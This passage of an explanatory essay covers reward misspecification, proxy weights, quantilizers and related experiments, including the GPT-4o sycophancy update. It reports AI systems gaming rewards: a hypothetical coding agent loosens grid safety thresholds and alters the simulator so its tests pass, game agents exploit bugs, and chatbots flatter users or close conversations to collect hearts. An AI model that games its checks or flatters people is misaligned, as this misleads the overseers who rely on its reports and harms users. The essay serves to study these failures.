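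| Corner | Satisfaction (*a*) | Meals (*b*) | Value to people (2*a* + *b*) | Agent's score (*a* + 2*b*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 5 | 1 | 11 | 7 |
| Upper right | 3.5 | 3.5 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Lower left | 2.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Bottom right | 1 | 5 | 7 | 11 |

The agent chooses the bottom right corner, which people like least of all the options in the rhombus. Here, swapping two fixed weights is enough to cause this, even with an ordinary value function.

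Cross and colleagues call such shapes possible but "not terribly natural". They are unnatural because an agent can usually make everything worse at once. A real restaurant could serve fewer meals without making anyone happier, so even the plan with no satisfaction beats some other feasible plan. At the opposite extreme, if people value *a* + *b* and the frontier is the straight line, every point on it is equally good, so no trade-off proxy does any harm. Cross and colleagues consider this case just as unnatural.

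### How likely a bad proxy is

Cross and colleagues prove that bad proxies exist, but acknowledge that this doesn't show such proxies are likely. To estimate how likely they are, one would need to know which value functions training tends to produce. Some evidence suggests that training neural networks tends to produce simple functions. But how simple a function is depends on the language used to describe it, and one can make almost any function as probable or improbable as one likes by choosing the language.

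A toy calculation shows roughly how much the assumption matters. Suppose the restaurant agent uses fixed weights, and its weight on satisfaction is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. On average, it achieves 84 per cent of the best value on the quarter circle and 75 per cent on the straight line. On the quarter circle, it falls below half only about 6 per cent of the time. These losses are modest, but nobody has shown that training spreads weights evenly, and the calculation leaves out every proxy that is not a weighted sum.

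### A proxy that is wrong about one state

An agent can also misjudge a particular state, even if it trades everything off correctly elsewhere. In another example from Cross and colleagues, an agent controls two switches at a railway junction. People give a value of 0.9 to letting both trains go straight, 0.7 and 0.4 to diverting one or the other, and 0 to diverting both, which makes them crash. The agent gives the first three settings the same values as people do but gives the crash a value of 1, so it chooses the crash.

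Ten switches have 1,024 possible settings. An agent wrong about only one of them would agree with people on more than 99.9 per cent of them, but it could still choose a crash. Cross and colleagues prove that if people consider no state perfect, the developers can rule out catastrophic proxies only by making sure that the agent is right about every state.

People are better protected when they are easier to please, meaning that more states are perfect for them. No score can be higher than 1, so an agent that correctly gives 1 to a perfect state has no reason to abandon it for a bad one. A catastrophic proxy therefore has to be wrong about every perfect state and at least one other, provided that people's values take at least three levels. If 100 of the 1,024 settings were perfect, the agent would have to be wrong about at least 101, or almost 10 per cent, and developers would have a much better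 chance of noticing the errors.

In a world that varies continuously, no test based on sampling states is strict enough. Cross and colleagues construct a proxy by taking people's own value function and adding a spike at the state people like least, so that the agent scores this state highest. They can always make the spike narrow enough to pass the test. They don't consider this proxy natural, and they expect most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned.

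A weak agent would rarely find the spike anyway. Suppose there are a million equally likely states, and the agent wrongly scores one of them, a disaster, at 1 and correctly scores the rest at 0.9. In the version of the model where *k* measures optimisation power, the agent ends in the disaster 0.015 per cent of the time at *k* = 50, about 2 per cent at *k* = 100 and 99.8 per cent at *k* = 200. Tests of a weak agent would therefore give almost no warning about a strong one with the same values.

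### A small reward for a means

The mistakes so far concern things people value for their own sake. An objective can also reward a step towards a goal as if it were the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a world with three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, where the reward is 0. From there it can try to move to an intermediate state, which loses it 1 point per step, and then to the goal, which earns a large reward. After reaching the goal, it returns to the common state.

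Suppose the goal is worth 100 points and each attempt to leave the common state succeeds one time in a hundred. A full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 99 points, or 0.97 per step. Now suppose the objective mistakenly gives 5 points, instead of −1, for each step in the intermediate state. Under this objective, a full round earns 105 points, or about 1.03 per step, but staying in the intermediate state earns 5 per step. An agent that maximizes this objective therefore stays there forever, and its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest possible.

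A reward of just over 0.99 for the intermediate state, only about 1 per cent of the reward for the goal, would have the same effect. Marklund and colleagues prove that any confusion of means with ends in the objective, however slight, makes the agent get stuck if the goal is valuable enough and hard enough to revisit. The problem arises when the best states are hard to return to and some useful but unrewarding state is easy to stay in.

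Armstrong hoped that a small weight would be enough to protect something people want. Here, a small weight on something they don't want for itself completely determines the agent's behavior, because the agent can collect the reward at every step. A reward's influence depends on how often the agent can earn it as well as on its size, so any rule about small weights should account for both.

Learning from human choices can introduce this mistake. If Alice picks vegetables over ice cream, an AI may conclude that she likes the taste, even if she dislikes it and only wants to be healthy. Developers often train reward models by asking people to compare short clips of behaviour. People tend to prefer clips that end in a promising position, so the model learns to assign reward to the position itself. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons of single steps, a standard method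 can learn only how promising each state is. In their three-state world, the resulting agent stays in the intermediate state.

Marklund and colleagues point to a 2018 experiment in which Ibarz and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games with learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player climbs a ladder on the way to a key, the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Similarly, an AI therapist treating a patient who washes her hands compulsively might earn reward each time she resists washing for a minute. It could then keep setting one-minute exercises and never cure her, since a cured patient stops coming. Marklund and colleagues note that a well-meaning provider would fix this once it noticed, but the therapist might then get stuck on another intermediate step. Their theorem covers only the three-state world, and they expect real reward models to confuse means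 and ends in less tidy ways than their definition requires.

### How much information a safe objective needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund and colleagues argue that there are far too many mistakes to fix each one as it appears. They imagine a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid and earns reward for keeping outages low and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent therefore loosens the thresholds, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. These changes reduce outages but increase the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

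They define a catastrophe by comparing two kinds of ignorance. An agent that knows nothing about the world does little harm. An untrained robot, for example, just falls over. A superintelligent robot that maximises a random objective might rearrange the whole world. They call a result catastrophic if it is worse than a chosen threshold between these two outcomes. Armstrong's definition of an adequate outcome also uses the second of these as its yardstick.

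Their main theorem gives the least information an objective must contain to keep a highly capable agent above the threshold. In the simplest version of the model, each outcome is either safe or unsafe, independently of the others. The minimum number of bits is

(1/*p*) × [*v* log₂(*v*/*s*) + (1 − *v*) log₂((1 − *v*)/(1 − *s*))]

where *s* is the share of outcomes that are safe, *v* is the required chance of a safe result, and *p* is the chance that the agent can bring about any given outcome. The part in square brackets measures how much better than luck the agent has to do. The factor 1/*p* is there because knowing one safe outcome is not enough. If that outcome turns out to be impossible, the agent needs another, and on average it has to go through 1/*p* of them before it finds one it can achieve.

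If one outcome in a thousand is safe, the required chance is 50 per cent, and *p* is one in a million, the objective needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. A person's choice between two answers supplies at most one bit, so this would take at least 4 million choices, which is a lot but not impossible. Marklund and colleagues think the coding agent might need far more. An outcome there is a complete record of future requests, data and logs, which might take terabytes to specify, and they think the agent might need millions or billions of them.

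These estimates depend heavily on assuming that outcomes are independent. Two futures that differ by one line in a log should be about equally safe, but in the model, learning about one reveals nothing about the other. Marklund and colleagues also prove a version in which outcomes fall into groups of equal value. They argue that grouping may not help, because similar outcomes are likely to be possible or impossible together. That seems right for narrow groups, but a group as broad as "the power stays on and the safety systems work" would nearly always contain something the agent could achieve. With *p* close to 1, the minimum in the example above falls to about 4 bits. The theorem therefore gives a strong reason for concern only if people cannot describe what they want in such broad terms.

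### Setting a limit on optimisation

Both research groups conclude that developers should limit how strongly an AI optimises a fixed objective. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, reach this conclusion by treating a proxy score as the true value plus an error. Choosing the highest scores selects for both high true value and large errors. More optimisation keeps helping if extreme errors are rarer than extreme true values, but if they are more common, the top scores come mostly from errors and further optimisation becomes useless or harmful. Nobody can measure the errors without knowing the true value, so nobody can predict where the harm begins. Maier and colleagues therefore want developers to stop training early or restrict the model's size.

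But the same ignorance makes the limit hard to set. If developers cannot find the point where optimisation starts to do harm, they cannot be sure that their limit comes before it. This is why the stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues needed a known bound on the proxy's error.

The researcher Jessica Taylor proposed *quantilizers*, which rely on familiar behaviour instead. A quantilizer starts with a *base distribution*, which lists possible actions with a probability for each, such as the plans a human manager might adopt. It then picks at random from the top-scoring 10 per cent, or some other share, of that distribution. *New paper* (2015), a summary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, gives her central result. The expected harm from a 10 per cent quantilizer is at most ten times the expected harm from the base distribution, and for a 1 per cent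 quantilizer it is at most a hundred times. The limit holds because restricting the choice to a tenth of the distribution makes each remaining action at most ten times as likely as before.

If one plan in 10,000 would poison the customers, a 10 per cent quantilizer has at most a one-in-1,000 chance of choosing it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to taking a random apple from a large heap with one rotten apple. A maximiser might pick the rotten one every time. *Explained simply quantilizers* stresses Taylor's further result that, if people know only that the base distribution keeps the actual harm low on average, no other method can offer a better guarantee.

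### Rare disasters and steady errors

Quantilizers handle the spike very well. If one of a million equally likely states is a disaster that the agent scores highest, a 10 per cent quantilizer chooses it on average once in 100,000 tries.

They help much less with wrong weights. If human managers' plans are spread evenly along the earlier straight-line frontier, a plan picked at random achieves 75 per cent of the best value on average. An agent that maximises *a* + 2*b* achieves 50 per cent, and a 10 per cent quantilizer with the same score achieves about 53 per cent. The error affects every plan's score, so any high-scoring plan is a poor choice. If the managers' plans all give satisfaction between 0.4 and 0.6, the quantilizer achieves about 70 per cent, but so would a maximiser choosing from the same plans. In that case the managers' good sense protects the customers, and correcting the weights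 would help far more than restraining the agent.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the penalty for straying from a model's original behaviour is a looser restraint. It uses the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is the logarithm of how many times more likely each action has become, averaged over the actions the new model takes. Because it is an average, it allows a few actions to become vastly more likely. By this measure, a model that strays as far as a 10 per cent quantilizer could still choose a disaster about 20 per cent of the time, even if the original model would choose it only one time in a million.

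The quantilizer's guarantee weakens when an agent makes many decisions, and MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose a disaster requires ten particular steps in a row, each of which a human would take one time in ten. The human would complete the sequence by chance about once in ten billion attempts. A 10 per cent quantilizer that chooses each step separately could complete it every time, if those steps score highest. Choosing among whole plans restores the original bound but requires a base distribution over them.

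*Embedded Agency* asks where a trusted distribution would come from. Human behaviour is an obvious candidate, but it contains few examples of the unusual things people might want a very capable AI to do. The choice of distribution also affects whether the agent seeks power. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) analyses quantilizers, among other decision rules, using a base distribution that treats all options as equally likely. MIRI hopes that a quantilizer would be less likely to seize resources if doing so were very unusual in its base distribution.

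Nobody has settled how to build a quantilizer either. In a discussion on the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought, one participant called training one an open problem. *Explained simply quantilizers* describes a simpler method that is almost as good, which is to sample several actions and take the best. With ten samples, no action becomes more than ten times as likely as it would be with one, so the same limit on expected harm applies.

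In its safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind does not expect the benefits of such methods to justify the loss in performance. These methods restrict an agent's planning everywhere, even on tasks where a full search would do no harm. The restaurant's owners would lose many good menus along with the few dangerous ones.

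## Trained systems whose rewards had the wrong weights

The restaurant agent is hypothetical, and the proofs about it don't show how often a wrong weight does harm in trained systems. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran an early systematic test of this. They wrote nine faulty rewards for agents in four simulated environments, trained agents of different sizes on each, and then scored the agents on the correct reward.

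In the traffic simulation, the agent drives a few cars among human-like drivers. In the epidemic simulation, it sets social-distancing rules for a population modelled on Austin, Texas. Another agent gives insulin to a diabetic patient, and the last plays *Riverraid*, an Atari game about flying a plane over a river.

Pan and colleagues sorted the faults into three types. A *misweighted* reward includes everything that matters but in the wrong proportions, as the restaurant agent's did. A reward with an *ontological* fault measures something other than what people want, and one with a fault of *scope* measures the right thing in too small an area. The table shows how the results changed as the agents' neural networks grew.

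| Environment | Fault in the reward | Type | Did true reward fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | Misweighted | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Misweighted | Yes, suddenly |
| Epidemic | Too small a penalty for illness | Misweighted | No |
| *Riverraid* | Too small a penalty for jerky movement | Misweighted | No |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of commuting time | Ontological | Yes, suddenly |
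| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Ontological | Yes, suddenly |
| Insulin | Health risk instead of cost | Ontological | Yes, gradually |
| *Riverraid* | Survival without shooting instead of game score | Ontological | No |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a merge | Scope | Yes, suddenly |

One of the four misweighted rewards lowered true performance, compared with three of the four rewards that measured the wrong thing. The one reward whose scope was too narrow also lowered it.

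Whether some of these results are failures depends on whose interests count. The larger insulin agents reduced health risk, as they were trained to do, but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so preventing one visit pays for about 4,200 units. The larger agents spent more on insulin than they saved on emergency visits, which is a failure only for a patient who needs the cheapest treatment.

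Agents in *Riverraid* were trained on the wrong measure, surviving while shooting as little as possible, but most still learned to fly well and scored points by passing checkpoints. A few instead found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, which let them survive without playing.

### Political cost at zero and lane changes at too little

The epidemic agent sees test results each day and can tighten, relax or keep the current rules. Its true reward counts public health, the economy and political cost, but the reward it trained on gave political cost zero weight. Larger agents tightened the rules earlier than smaller ones, which kept intensive-care use and average restrictions low but meant imposing strict rules while the public could see few signs of illness. Pan and colleagues count that as a political cost because it may provoke unrest.

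The agent gave up the attribute it ignored to gain more of those it counted, as the theorems on omitted attributes would predict. It is less clear whether people would mind, since many might accept early restrictions in return for fewer overall. The size of the loss depends on the weight of political cost in the true reward.

The tally also depends on how this fault is labeled. Pan and colleagues call it ontological, but leaving political cost out of the reward is the same as giving it a weight of zero. If the omission counts as a weighting fault, two of the five weighting faults did harm, as did two of the three remaining wrong measures.

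The lane-change agents drove between one and four cars through a bottleneck where four lanes narrow to two and then to one. Their reward included every relevant attribute but penalised lane changes too lightly. True reward dropped sharply once the agents were large enough. As in the theoretical example of the restaurant agent, giving every attribute a positive weight did not prevent the harm.

Even the acceleration fault may have been harmful, although the table lists it as harmless. The table records only whether agents did worse as they grew, and an agent can do badly without showing that trend. For a later experiment, one of the researchers labelled each trained agent acceptable or problematic by comparing its true reward with that of the others. The problematic agents included seven of the ten with a misweighted reward on the merging road and nine of the twelve in the bottleneck.

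### Why the drops were sudden

In four of the five harmful cases, true reward fell abruptly at some network size. Pan and colleagues call this a *phase transition* and explain it by a change of strategy, which is easiest to see in the case where average speed replaced commuting time.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 19 cars are on a highway and the agent controls a 20th car that is waiting to merge. If it merges, everyone slows to 54 miles per hour and a nine-mile trip takes ten minutes. If it stays put, the other 19 drive at 60 and the average speed of all 20 is 57. But if the stationary car waits an hour before it can go, the average trip takes 12 minutes. A stopped car can lower the average speed only by a limited amount, but its commuting time keeps growing as it waits.

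The smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the traffic slightly, while the larger ones learned to stop instead. Because a car either merges or doesn't, an agent's behaviour changes abruptly once it is capable enough to find the higher-scoring strategy. Tests on smaller agents would have given little warning of this change, much as a weak agent in the railway example would rarely have found the disaster, even though it scored that outcome highest.

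Pan and colleagues tried to catch such changes by comparing each agent's actions with those of a smaller agent they trusted. They scored each detector by how often it would rate a randomly chosen problematic agent as more suspicious than an acceptable one, so guessing would score 50 per cent. Some detectors reached almost 90 per cent on one task, but every detector fell below 60 per cent on at least one other.

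Checking whether the faulty reward correlated with the true one would not have helped much either, because in most cases the two had a strong positive correlation, even in agents that had learned to exploit the difference.

Network size is also only one form of optimisation power. The misweighted *Riverraid* reward counts as harmless in the table, but when Pan and colleagues trained an agent on it for longer, true reward rose at first and then fell. In the traffic simulation, giving the agent finer control of its acceleration lowered true reward while the faulty reward stayed about the same. "No" in the table therefore means only that nothing went wrong as the networks grew, and the weights may still be unsafe.

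The nine cases cannot show how often wrong weights do harm, because the researchers chose the faults and a different nine might have given a different tally. If five of the nine were going to go wrong regardless of the type of fault, chance alone would put at most one of those five among the four misweighted rewards about one time in six. The experiments also help little in finding a safe minimum weight, because the researchers did not vary the size of each weighting mistake step by step.

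### Sweeping the weights in language models

Unlike Pan and colleagues, researchers who train language models on several rewards train copies of the same model with different weights and look for the point where behaviour gets worse. This is the nearest thing to an experiment on Armstrong's range from 5 to 95 per cent, although the rewards are much narrower than human preferences.

In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) trained a model to summarise news articles using one reward for completeness and another for factual accuracy, and tried the full range of weights between them. They also tried a method that needed less training, in which they trained one copy on each reward and then averaged the two networks' parameters in different proportions. Both methods produced a similar frontier, which bulged outwards from the straight line between the two extremes. On a frontier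 of this shape, the weights can shift a little without much effect. But the same kind of reward models both trained and judged the networks, so the experiment could not reveal anything that the rewards missed.

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, trained a language model on a helpfulness score minus a weighted harm score. They multiplied the harm score by 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100, which put about 1, 33, 50, 67, 83, 91 or 99 per cent of the total weight on avoiding harm. The two lowest and the three highest settings over-optimised one goal at the expense of the other. Dai and colleagues do not report this for 50 and 67 per cent, but they found that even those weights did not effectively resolve the tension between the two goals.

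The range of weights that avoided over-optimisation is far narrower than Armstrong's. But the percentages would have been different if Dai and colleagues had put the two scores on a common scale, and an unbalanced chatbot is a much milder failure than the disasters Armstrong had in mind.

An adaptive weight did better than any of the seven fixed ones. During training, the weight on harm rose whenever the average harm score exceeded a limit and fell once the score was back within it. This works like a guaranteed floor, because the developers choose an acceptable level of harm and the weight adjusts to meet it. Over three rounds of this training, with new hostile prompts added along the way, the share of harmful responses on their test prompts fell from 53 to 2.5 per cent.

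More recent sweeps also show a middle region where the exact weights make little difference. *Don't Walk the Line* (2025) reports on a model trained on a general reward and a safety reward. Raising the safety reward's share from 50 to 67 per cent changed the helpfulness score from 2.75 to 2.74 and the harmfulness score from 0.03 to 0.04. Before this training, the model had scored 2.72 and 0.19. Having a safety reward at all therefore mattered much more than adjusting its weight within this range.

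*Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (2026) trained small models to answer questions with software tools, using one reward for accuracy and another for using the tools sparingly. It varied the weights of these rewards further in one direction.

| Weight on accuracy | Maths problems correct | Tool calls | Factual questions correct | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
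| 20% | 71.5% | 0.6 | 41.3% | 0.6 |
| 40% | 78.2% | 0.8 | 47.5% | 0.8 |
| 50% | 79.2% | 0.9 | 47.6% | 0.8 |
| 60% | 80.0% | 0.9 | 48.0% | 0.9 |
| 80% | 78.7% | 1.1 | 47.6% | 1.0 |

Accuracy on the maths problems varies by less than two points across settings from 40 to 80 per cent, but at 20 per cent it is almost seven points lower than at 40. The sweep didn't go below 20 per cent, so it doesn't show what would happen at 5 per cent.

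A large change in weight sometimes affects only how a model says something. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) gives sample answers from models with weights of 80 and 50 per cent on harmlessness. When a user asked for sexually explicit fiction, both refused, but the model at 50 per cent offered to write a romantic scene instead. When a user asked for ordinary advice, both recommended the same steps in different tones. These are single examples, and average scores could hide rarer, more serious differences.

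In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) tested prompts where helpfulness and safety conflicted, because people had judged the more helpful of two answers to be the less safe one. They turned Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into 329 criteria, such as overstating certainty or giving needlessly harsh feedback, and used 89 of them in a weighted reward. As they raised the weight on fulfilling requests, three models became both more helpful and more harmful, including on kinds of harmful request that the researchers had left out of the training data.

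This method lets developers choose a point on the trade-off, but the best point remains a matter of judgement. Gaebler and colleagues also used only weak optimisation, training the model to imitate the highest-scoring answer from a fixed set for each prompt. They acknowledge that stronger optimisation might lead models to exploit the reward, and that developers cannot control any behaviour missing from the criteria.

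### Weights that barely steer

In other experiments, changing a weight did little or pushed the model in the wrong direction. *GDPO* describes a model that earned one reward for solving maths problems and another for keeping its answers under 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Shortening an answer is much easier than correcting it. The researchers kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 and then to 0.5, which hardly affected how often answers ran over the limit. That rate changed clearly only at 0.25, when length had a fifth of the total weight.

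Changing the rule worked better than changing the weight. When the model received the length reward only for correct answers, its accuracy on problems from a difficult mathematics competition rose from 53.1 to 57.7 per cent. The share of answers over the limit also rose, from 0.2 to 12.3 per cent, but remained well below the 85.6 per cent recorded before training. Lowering the weight on length also had a steadier effect under the new rule.

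*Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a more complete failure. The task was to produce formal models of processes, with separate rewards for different kinds of quality. For an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama, putting more weight on one kind of quality did not improve that quality. For a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen, every uneven weighting raised pragmatic quality (roughly, how easily people can understand the result) and lowered syntactic quality, even when syntax was weighted more heavily. The paper suggests that simplifying the output was the easiest way for the model to improve its score, whatever the weights.

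Raising an attribute's weight may therefore not help it at all, so developers have to measure the behaviour of the trained model.

### A weight of 1 per cent that ruins training

Small weights can also have large effects. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) studies models that reason at length before answering. The researchers gave a bonus for short correct answers and tried adding a penalty for long wrong ones, with a penalty weight of 0, 0.01, 0.05 or 0.10. With every positive weight, sustained training eventually made the model's reasoning shrink to very little and its accuracy fall. Removing the penalty eliminated the main cause of this collapse, although training could still become unstable by chance.

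A likely reason is that the training method, which Ichihara and colleagues also studied, divides the differences in reward within each group of answers by their standard deviation. Suppose all four answers in a group are wrong, and they are 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens long. With a penalty of 0.01 per thousand tokens, the shortest answer scores 0.015 above the average. The standard deviation is about 0.011, so the answer gets a signal of about 1.34. With a penalty of 0.10, both numbers are ten times as large, so the signal is the same. With no penalty, all four answers score the same and the group has no effect on the model. On problems the model cannot solve, every positive penalty therefore pushes it towards shorter answers equally strongly.

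In the translation models discussed earlier, one reward overwhelmed another, and dividing rewards by their standard deviation fixed the problem. Here, the same kind of correction makes a negligible reward strong, because nothing else in the group varies. Two rewards can be on a common scale across all problems without being on one within each problem.

*The Policy Cliff* (2025) derives a related jump for an ideal maximiser. If two answers earn exactly the same reward, a model may give each half the time. Any bonus for one, however small, makes it the only best answer, so a perfect maximiser gives it every time. For example, if a model could answer a question equally well in free text or in a structured data format, a tiny bonus for the structured format could make the model switch to it abruptly.

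The reward the model can earn changes only slightly at such a jump, so the jump does serious harm only if people care about some difference between the two answers that the reward leaves out. Penalising the model for straying from its original behaviour makes the change more gradual. Cross and colleagues' formula for an agent with optimisation power *k* also gives a gradual change. At *k* = 10, a bonus of 0.01 raises the chance of the favoured answer from 50 to only 52.5 per cent, while a bonus of 0.5 raises it to 99.3 per cent.

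### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta tested adding a small weight on users' preferences. Users of Meta's chatbot can react to a message with a heart, which Meta calls a "Love" reaction, but only about one message in a thousand gets one. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts and added it to the existing rewards for helpfulness and safety, whose weights stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. They then compared three versions of the chatbot in live use, with at least a million prompts for each.

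| Weight on hearts | Share of total weight | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 9% | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 23% | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages that include "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. With a weight of 0.3, the chatbot began to end conversations for no reason. When one user typed gibberish, it said goodbye again and again. Han and colleagues saw no such repetition at 0.1, which they judged a healthy balance.

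But the model had already begun to change at a weight of 0.1, when no one could yet see it in a conversation. More than half of the rise in "bye" had happened at that weight, and both versions asked only about half as many follow-up questions as the original model. Safety scores also fell by similar amounts in both. Users seldom give a refusal a heart, even when refusing is right, so the new reward worked against the safety reward.

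Adding a reward also shrinks the other rewards' share of the total weight, even if their own weights stay the same. When hearts were added at a weight of 0.3, helpfulness fell from 70 to 54 per cent of the total and safety from 30 to 23 per cent. Han and colleagues suggest counting hearts only when an answer also scores highly for helpfulness. This kind of condition worked for answer length in *GDPO*.

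A reward can favour *sycophancy*, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, even when its designers have ruled it out. Gaebler and colleagues set the starting weights of their criteria by asking each model to rank answers according to Claude's constitution, which discourages sycophancy. The weights they derived from the rankings by Google's Gemma model still rewarded it. Because sycophancy was a separate criterion, the researchers could see the mistake and replace the reward with a penalty.

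They then asked models to rate the same piece of writing for a user who liked it and for one who didn't. A stronger penalty narrowed the gap between the two ratings in all three models they trained, including for kinds of writing they had left out of training. Some of the gap remained, partly because the graders that scored answers for sycophancy made mistakes.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

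In ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week, OpenAI ran into the same conflict between pleasing users and serving them. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

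OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, for things like correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and added more recent data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the influence of its main reward, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". User ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, which probably made the shift towards sycophancy worse.

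Nobody had set the weight on honesty to zero, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI has not said what the weights were or how much each change contributed, and it called its explanation an early assessment, so we can't tell from this case how small a weight is too small. But the case does show that shifting influence from one reward to another can spoil a widely used system even when both weights are positive, although OpenAI could undo the damage to the model within days.

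OpenAI did not catch the problem in testing. The update did well on the company's standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations required before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But that trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the new reward had trained the model to earn, so it was unlikely to reveal what was wrong with the reward. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

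Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and would hold back a model over behaviour problems even when the numbers looked good. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would instead give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That may be a better goal, but it is harder to turn into a reward. Han and colleagues could predict changes in the rate of hearts very accurately before releasing a model, but they warn that long-term signals, such as whether people keep using a chatbot, can be much harder to model.

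## Wishes to harm others, and the wishes of minorities

A reward built from users' ratings combines the wishes of millions of people. Some of them want things that would hurt others, and some want things that hardly anyone else wants. Taken literally, the claim that an AI should give every human preference some weight applies to a sadist's wishes as well as a minority's. The well-known theorem in economics that seems to support this claim is about the weight each person gets, not the weight each of their wishes gets.

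### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi argued that anyone who decides for a group should add up its members' value functions, each multiplied by a weight. He assumed that the members and the planner who acts for them all maximise *expected utility*, meaning that they score every possible outcome, multiply each score by its probability, and choose the option with the highest total. He also assumed a *Pareto condition*, which requires the planner to follow the members when they all agree.

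Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, illustrate the argument with an example about fruit. Ann and Bob both like bananas most and coconuts least, so a banana scores 1 for each of them and a coconut 0. Suppose Ann is indifferent between an apple and a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of a banana and a 20 per cent chance of a coconut. An apple then scores 0.8 for her. Suppose a strawberry scores 0.6 for Bob by the same method. The planner wants to know how good it would be to give Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry.

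Suppose a planner is comparing two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives them both coconuts. In the second, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. Ann has an even chance of an apple either way, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry, so neither prefers one toss to the other. By the Pareto condition, the planner must rate the tosses equally. If two coconuts are worth 0, then giving Ann the apple and Bob the strawberry is worth the sum of two other outcomes, one where Ann gets the apple and Bob a coconut, and one where Bob gets the strawberry and Ann a coconut.

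Ann values the apple as much as an 80 per cent chance of a banana. Since Bob gets a coconut either way, the planner values giving Ann the apple at 0.8 times the value of giving her the banana. The planner's value for Ann's banana is her weight. If she and Bob both have a weight of 0.5, the apple and strawberry together are worth 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.7.

*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) mentions a mistake in Harsanyi's original proof. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk trace a gap in the proof to an unstated assumption that any outcome for one person can occur alongside any outcome for another. Later proofs don't need that assumption, so the theorem still holds.

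### Which Pareto condition rules out zero

The signs of the weights depend on how strong the Pareto condition is. The table combines results from Mongin and Pivato's *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* (2018) and Nascimento's *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025).

| Condition | What it requires of the planner | Possible weights |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto indifference | Be indifferent between two options if everyone else is | Positive, zero or negative |
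| Semistrong Pareto | Rate an option at least as good as another if everyone else does | Positive or zero |
| Strong Pareto | Also prefer the option if at least one person prefers it and nobody prefers the other | Positive |

Harsanyi's 1955 version used only the first condition, which would let the planner count Bob's wishes against him. Semistrong Pareto prevents that but still allows the planner to ignore him. With a weight of zero on Bob, the planner doesn't care whether he gets a strawberry or a coconut as long as Ann's fruit stays the same. Strong Pareto forbids this, because Bob prefers the strawberry and Ann doesn't object. The one harmless exception is when Ann and Bob want exactly the same things, because the planner can then put all the weight on Ann without treating Bob any worse.

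Strong Pareto therefore supports a ban on giving any person zero weight, but it sets no minimum. Because the unit of each person's scale is arbitrary, one can always rescale people's value functions to make the weights equal, as Mongin and Pivato point out. Rescaling cannot make a zero weight positive, so zero differs from other weights on any scale, but we must choose a common scale to distinguish a small weight from a large one.

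The theorem also requires people to agree about probabilities. Suppose Ann and Bob are considering a duel. Each scores winning at 1, losing at 0 and peace at 0.6, and each is 90 per cent sure of winning, so both want to fight. A planner who gives each of them a weight of 1 scores the duel at 1, whoever wins, and peace at 1.2. Mongin and Pivato describe a proof that, when two people differ in both their tastes and their beliefs, no planner who maximises expected utility can satisfy Strong Pareto. Such a planner can satisfy Pareto indifference, but only by giving one of the two people zero weight. It seems better to overrule both Ann and Bob, since they cannot both be right about who will win.

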